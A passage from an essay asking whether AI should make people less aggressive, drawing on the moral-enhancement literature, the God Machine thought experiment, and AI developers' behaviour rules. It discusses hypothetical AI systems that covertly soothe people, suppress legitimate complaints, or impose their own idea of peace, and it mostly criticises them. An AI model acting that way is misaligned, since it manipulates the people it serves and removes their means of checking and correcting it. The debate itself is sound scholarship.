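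The baobab belief can be wrong because there is a fact about where baobabs grow. Some philosophers think moral facts depend on people's attitudes, as the rules of etiquette do. If so, evolution may have helped create those facts rather than hidden them from us. Dale and Saad doubt that this protects our values completely, because people may want to take a value's origins into account. One man might stop respecting his desire for revenge after learning that it evolved to deter thieves, while another might not care. An AI that took this view would have to find out what each man thought.

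Even a bad debunking argument could change an AI's values if the AI believed it. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could hide such arguments for long, since a capable system could find them online, or notice that somebody had removed them and wonder why. The two favour a "parliament" in which several moral views share influence over what the AI does. An argument against retribution might then reduce the influence of retributive views without giving full control to views that favour harmony.

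### Why aren't we calmer already?

*The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) proposes a test for altering evolved traits. Before giving people a pill that is supposed to improve them, we should ask why they haven't already evolved to be that way. If nobody knows, the pill may have a hidden drawback. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) mentions mice that scientists had engineered to have better memories, and that also turned out to be more sensitive to pain.

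One possible argument for a treatment that made people less vengeful is that conditions have changed. Bostrom and Ord use the comparison of a sweet tooth, which helped people when food was scarce but now makes many of us ill. Revenge may similarly have protected people who had no police or courts. The argument is weaker for people who still can't rely on the law. A shopkeeper in Copenhagen can call the police, but a drug dealer a few streets away has little more legal protection than a forager had.

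Another answer is that evolution favoured reproduction, and we want other things. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a drug that makes people more compassionate. They suspect we didn't evolve to be that compassionate because it would have made us worse at threatening "savage retaliation" and more likely to spare enemies who then came back. They think those effects could make the drug good for society today. Nearly the same argument applies to a drug that makes people less vengeful.

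The argument has a gap, though. Its supporting example is a single, unusually compassionate person born into a band of hunter-gatherers. Her companions can still threaten anyone who attacks the band, but they couldn't if they had all taken the drug. As with the retaliators described earlier, the damage might not show until most people had changed. So even a good case for calming one vengeful person doesn't establish that everybody should be calmed.

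Evolution is also limited in what it can build, because it usually works in small steps and each step has to be an advantage. Losing the appendix might have helped our ancestors, but a smaller appendix gets infected more easily, so evolution may have been unable to shrink it away. Peacocks are stuck with long tails, and elk with huge antlers, for a different reason: a male peacock with a short tail would not attract a mate. Bostrom and colleagues jokingly suggest that a governing body for peafowl might have made every male trim his feathers.

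A culture of honour traps men in a similar way, because no man can safely become milder on his own. An AI could get everyone to change together, which is probably the test's best argument for intervention. But the appendix suggests that a partial change could do harm. If an AI offered a calming treatment to volunteers, most would probably be fairly mild already, and the local bullies would then meet less resistance.

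Passing the test removes only one special reason for suspicion. Bostrom and colleagues stress that a treatment can still fail or have side effects. When several plausible explanations of a trait support different conclusions, they advise weighing the probabilities or finding out more. This applies to revenge, which may still deter people or may be a leftover that mostly causes misery. The truth probably differs between a tenant who lives near a small claims court and a herder who has no court nearby.

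### Would more aggression be better?

People often prefer whatever they already have. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. The researchers offered everyone six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the customers with reliable service chose the combination they already had. Of those with unreliable service, 58% also chose the combination they already had, and only 6% chose the other group's.

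Bostrom and Ord's *reversal test* checks for this bias. Someone who thinks reducing a trait would make things worse also considers whether increasing it would make things better. If they think both changes would be bad, they have to explain why the present level is better than any level near it.

Few people who object to making humanity less aggressive would want to make it more aggressive, so they need to explain why the present level is better than either alternative. Evolution is a weak justification, because in the hawk-dove model it produces more hawks than would be best for the average animal. A more convincing reason is that laws, habits and alliances suit people as they are, so a sudden change could do damage even if the new level were better. People might also think the possible losses are greater than the possible gains. Bostrom and Ord accept both as legitimate replies, but add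 that the disruption of a transition happens only once while its benefits last, and that unforeseen effects can be good as well as bad.

They also tell a story to separate the merits of a new level of intelligence from the difficulty of reaching it. A poison in the water supply makes everyone less intelligent, and a gene therapy makes up for the loss. When the poison disappears years later, people start to become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Surely nobody would add more poison to stop this.

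Removing lead from petrol may have made people less aggressive. Many researchers believe the lead made children more impulsive and, later, more violent, although they disagree about the size of the effect. Nobody wants to put the lead back to restore the old level of aggression. So if it is wrong for an AI to calm people, the reason can't simply be that they end up calmer.

The reversal test suits a single trait that can increase or decrease, but aggression covers several traits. Less of the urge to punch a stranger over a scraped car would clearly be better. If less willingness to object to unfair treatment would be bad, though, we should also ask whether more would be good, and it may well be. Most American victims of property crime don't go to the police, and many tenants presumably never question a deduction from their deposit. An AI might serve such people best by making them slightly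 more quarrelsome, which a designer who classed all conflict as harm would never consider.

### Anger that does no good

Bostrom and Ord's test concerns consequences, but some people value anger for other reasons. Imagine a cleaner whose employer has underpaid her for years. If she shows her anger, he will dismiss her, and if she hides it, she will lie awake. An AI that cared only about her welfare would help her feel less angry.

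The philosopher Amia Srinivasan argues in *The Aptness of Anger* (2018) that judging anger only by whether it helps could leave something out. A person can have good reason to be angry even when anger makes her life worse. Proportionate anger fits a real wrong whether or not it helps, much as fear fits a charging bull but not a harmless spider. Srinivasan also suggests that anger may be a way to appreciate an injustice rather than only know about it, just as someone can know from a guidebook that a painting is beautiful without appreciating its beauty.

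The cleaner therefore has to choose between feeling an anger that fits her situation and protecting her own interests. Srinivasan calls this an *affective injustice*, a wrong on top of the unpaid wages. This doesn't mean she should shout at her employer. A good adviser could tell her that she is right to be angry and that showing it this week would probably get her fired. An adviser who told her only to calm down would imply that her anger was the problem.

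Martha Nussbaum had taken a much less favourable view of anger in *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016). She thinks ordinary anger includes a wish for payback, which makes no sense because making the offender suffer doesn't restore what the victim lost. It can restore the victim's standing relative to the offender, but she thinks a person who wants this cares too much about status. She recommends moving quickly to asking what would do some good. She exempts a rare kind, "Transition-Anger", which consists of the thought that something is outrageous and that somebody should do something about it. She also grants that ordinary anger has some use as a signal, a motive and a deterrent.

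Srinivasan denies that anger has to involve a wish for payback. An angry person may want the offender to recognise what he did. If so, an apology can satisfy her, but an accident that injures him can't. Anger probably varies in this respect. The tenant who wanted to see his landlord squirm had the kind of anger Nussbaum criticises, while the cleaner may want only her wages and an admission.

In practice, Nussbaum and Srinivasan differ less than they seem to about what an AI should do. Both would want the cleaner to be able to protest, and neither defends cruelty. They would disagree about an assistant that tried to talk her out of her anger while helping her claim the money. Nussbaum would probably approve if it left her sense of outrage alone, while Srinivasan would question its right to treat a fitting response as something to cure.

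Calls for calm can also favour whoever already has the advantage. In his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), Martin Luther King criticised moderates who preferred "a negative peace which is the absence of tension" to justice. They kept telling black Americans to wait, and waiting left segregation in place. Similarly, if an AI calms a landlord and tenant equally in a dispute over a deposit and they stop arguing, the landlord keeps the money because he already holds it.

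But calm doesn't always help the powerful. Strong men seem to win more of their conflicts by getting angry, and a wife is much better off if her violent husband becomes calmer. An AI could ask what each side would have if the argument stopped today. If one side would keep something that may belong to the other, calming them favours the side that keeps it. King wanted people to create more tension, but without violence.

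### The freedom to do wrong

Philosophers were debating *moral enhancement*, the use of technical means to improve people's characters, well before AI could attempt it. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that our moral psychology evolved for small groups with simple weapons. We care about people near us but find it hard to care much about distant or future ones, and technology now allows a few people to kill millions. Persson and Savulescu therefore want research into drugs or other biological treatments that could supplement moral education.

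In a 2008 paper, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu suggested that a safe and effective treatment to improve people's moral character should be compulsory, like education or fluoride in the water, because the people who most need it are the least likely to volunteer. Even compulsory treatment might not remove the danger of mass killing. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass death (an invented figure), a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 such people, and a treatment that worked on 99% of them would still leave 80. Controls on access to dangerous pathogens might reduce the risk more, without changing anyone's character.

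Persson and Savulescu regard altruism and a sense of justice as the core of morality, and they don't want people to become merely docile. They connect the sense of justice with returning favours and with anger at those who cheat, so by their own account a drug that removed such anger might make people morally worse.

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), John Harris replied that there is no virtue in doing what one cannot help doing, so a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would also take away the point of doing right. He borrows from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes humans able to stand but free to fall. He adds that the dispositions that lead people to do wrong are often the ones they need to do right. Strong dislike of a person can be bigotry, but it can also be a reasonable response to a torturer. Harris would rather improve people's reasoning so that they can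 tell when such dislike is reasonable.

The argument about virtue is less convincing than the one about dispositions. Most people could never bring themselves to murder a friend, and nobody thinks less of their friendship for it. Persson and Savulescu similarly reply that enhanced people would be no less free than people who are naturally good. But it is hard to see how a treatment could remove hatred of the innocent without also removing hatred of torturers, unless it changed people's beliefs about who is innocent.

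In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom, and the God Machine* (2012), Savulescu and Persson imagine a way to avoid this problem without changing people's characters. A computer called the God Machine monitors everyone's thoughts. When somebody is about to commit murder or another grave wrong, it changes his intention, and he believes he has changed his own mind. It ignores lies, petty cheating and other minor wrongs. People who would never have tried to murder anyone lose no freedom they would have used. Would-be murderers do lose some freedom, but Savulescu and Persson think saving their victims is worth it. If people chose to connect themselves to the machine, they would resemble Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely.

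The God Machine would interfere much less with ordinary conflict than a system that minimised disputes. Tenants could still complain, bear grudges and organise boycotts. But somebody would have to decide which killings are wrong. In 1939 a German carpenter, Georg Elser, planted a bomb in a Munich beer hall to kill Hitler. Hitler left early, and the bomb killed eight other people. A machine that blocked every planned killing would have stopped Elser. If the machine allowed exceptions, somebody would have had to decide whether Hitler deserved to live, and in Germany in 1939 that would have been Hitler's government.

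The machine's secrecy is also troubling. A lock on a gun can prevent the same murder, but a man whose gun won't fire knows that something has stopped him, so he can complain, and other people can argue about whether the lock should be there. If the machine removes his intention instead, he doesn't know that there is anything to complain about. If the machine's owner gradually lowered the threshold from murder to treason and then to insulting an official, people would notice at most that they kept changing their minds.

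Price and Vold, two Cambridge philosophers, think that making AI safe could put it in this role. They argue that powerful machines that behaved only as well as people do would be dangerous, because people ignore the suffering of strangers and sometimes add to it. So we should want machines with better morals than ours. Such machines would discourage things we now take for granted, perhaps including favouring our own group. Price and Vold fear that we might end up in "a well-curated moral zoo" and might not even notice the restrictions.

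They concede that losing the freedom to behave badly can be progress, and mention slavery, child labour and smoking in restaurants. In those cases, though, people fought for the restrictions in public. A smoker knows about the ban, can argue against it and can vote for a party that promises to repeal it. Abolishing slavery also took conflict, including a war in the United States, so a machine that had kept everyone calm in 1850 might have helped to preserve it.

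### Whose idea of peace?

People can agree about everyday cases and still want very different things. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the writer Scott Alexander's comparison of moral views to railway lines that share a track through a city but end in different towns. Nearly everyone thinks stealing from the poor is wrong. Followers of different theories disagree only when someone takes each theory to its extreme, as a powerful AI might.

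The word "peace" could mislead a designer in this way. A tenants' union and a property company would both vote for "fewer destructive disputes". But if an AI pursued the union's idea of that as far as it could, landlords might lose every case, while under the company's idea nobody would bring a case at all. Carlsmith argues that if nobody should trust an AI with complete control because its values differ slightly from ours, the same worry applies to our neighbours, whose values also differ. He still thinks many people would use such power far better than an AI with an arbitrary goal.

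A vote would settle some of this, but somebody would first have to decide whose preferences count. Dale and Saad note that debunking arguments could lead designers to exclude people whose preferences come from hostility to outsiders. Excluding everyone who wants revenge would make a peaceful result more likely, but it would also settle much of the question before the vote.

Some people would prefer to leave the decision to the AI. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, reports that Alexander would tell a superintelligence with godlike benevolence to arrange the universe as it sees fit, which Zhou finds disturbing. A perfectly wise and good AI would presumably know which quarrels to leave alone. But people would need some way to find out whether the AI was wise and good, and to resist if it wasn't. An AI that began by making people agreeable would remove their means of checking.

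AI developers have so far taken a more modest position. OpenAI built the October 2026 version of its rules for how its models should behave around five values, including human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

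Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes an example in which a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help the user think it over, but it should leave the decision to the user, even if it thinks it can predict how the user will feel later. OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides" what people really want would undermine their agency. This warning goes against the spirit of Yudkowsky's proposal, in which an AI would act on its forecast of humanity's considered wishes.

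Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples are too easy to show a model what to do in difficult cases, and the angry email is fairly easy. A harder case would be if the underpaid cleaner had a hearing in three weeks, feared losing her nerve, and asked for help staying angry until then. Helping would respect her agency but might harm her sleep. A model that had learned to associate anger with regret might start to soothe her without asking.

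The rules also fit a private conversation better than a whole town. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users give instructions within the developers' limits. If a property company develops the deposit assistant, the company decides what the assistant is for, and the tenant is only its user. Newsroom America describes the new provisions on agency as defaults, so their value to the tenant depends on whether the company can change them.

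Anthropic published a constitution for its model, Claude, in January 2026. Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, says that he helped to write it. It relies more on character and judgement than OpenAI's document, which Mowshowitz describes as a set of principles and rules of action. Under the constitution, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and be wary of flattening the world's diversity. The constitution also includes a test for manipulation: if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. An assistant that discouraged tenants' claims because the town wanted fewer disputes would fail this test unless it was willing to tell the tenants why.

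The constitution also relies on one kind of conflict, the refusal to help someone seize power illegitimately. People who did so have usually needed soldiers, officials and others to cooperate, and enough refusals could stop them. Anthropic worries that AI could remove this check by replacing the soldiers and officials, so it asks Claude to refuse such work as a conscientious soldier would. A soldier who disobeys an order to fire on a crowd is engaging in conflict behaviour, often at great risk. If AI had made people too agreeable to disobey, the check would depend entirely on AI systems refusing.

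Neither document proves that the models behave as described, and private companies wrote both. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that OpenAI doesn't want control of AI concentrated in the hands of a few. But a resident whose town uses OpenAI's model can read the rules without having a vote on them, so the town would need its own rules about how its system may intervene in residents' quarrels.

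### Consent, reversal and evidence

Those rules could be stricter the harder an intervention is to refuse or undo. The table applies that principle to the range of actions described at the beginning. Its entries are judgements, and a town might reasonably dispute some of them.

| What the AI does | Who should agree | How people can undo it | What the town should know first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to write a threat | Nobody, since the user can still write it | The user writes it | That it doesn't refuse legitimate complaints too |
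| Suggests waiting before sending an angry letter | The user, who can ignore it | The user sends the letter | That users who wait are glad they did |
| Mediates | Both sides | Either side leaves | That the weaker side does no worse than with a human mediator |
| Hides hostile messages | The recipient, with notice to the sender | The recipient opens them | How many justified complaints it hides |
| Imposes fines | Voters, through a public law | Appeal or repeal | How often it makes mistakes, and against whom |
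| Calms a person who asks for help with his temper | That person | He stops, if the effect wears off | Trial results, including whether others start to exploit him |
| Calms a whole population | Everyone, which is probably impossible | Perhaps nobody can | Results from long trials in other towns, including wrongs that nobody reported |

A town needs to be much surer that a treatment to calm everyone will work if it can't stop the treatment once it has begun. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the treatment would bring 10 units of benefit a year for 20 years if it works as intended, and do 30 units of harm a year if it doesn't. If the town can spot a failure and stop after one year, it risks 30 units of harm for a possible benefit of 200, so trying the treatment is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 30/230, or 13%. If the town can't stop, it risks 600 units of harm over the 20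 years, and the chance has to be above 600/800, or 75%.

The lower figure assumes that somebody would notice the failure. People usually discover that a policy is hurting them through angry complaints, which this treatment would make less common. A town that could stop at any time might therefore never do so, in which case it would need to be 75% sure after all. Independent inspectors who had not taken the treatment could look for harm directly.

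Consent has a similar weakness. If the town asked its newly calm residents whether they approved of the treatment, most would probably say yes. Like the electricity customers, they might only prefer what they had got used to, but so might the residents who voted against the treatment beforehand. A temporary trial would help, because volunteers would have experienced both conditions when they decided, after the effect had worn off, whether they wanted it again. However, they could speak only for themselves.

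A man who wants to control his temper can reasonably accept treatment for it, as many people already do by attending anger-management courses. His neighbours have no right to insist that he stay angry to keep landlords afraid of him. His consent does not allow an AI to calm his neighbours as well.
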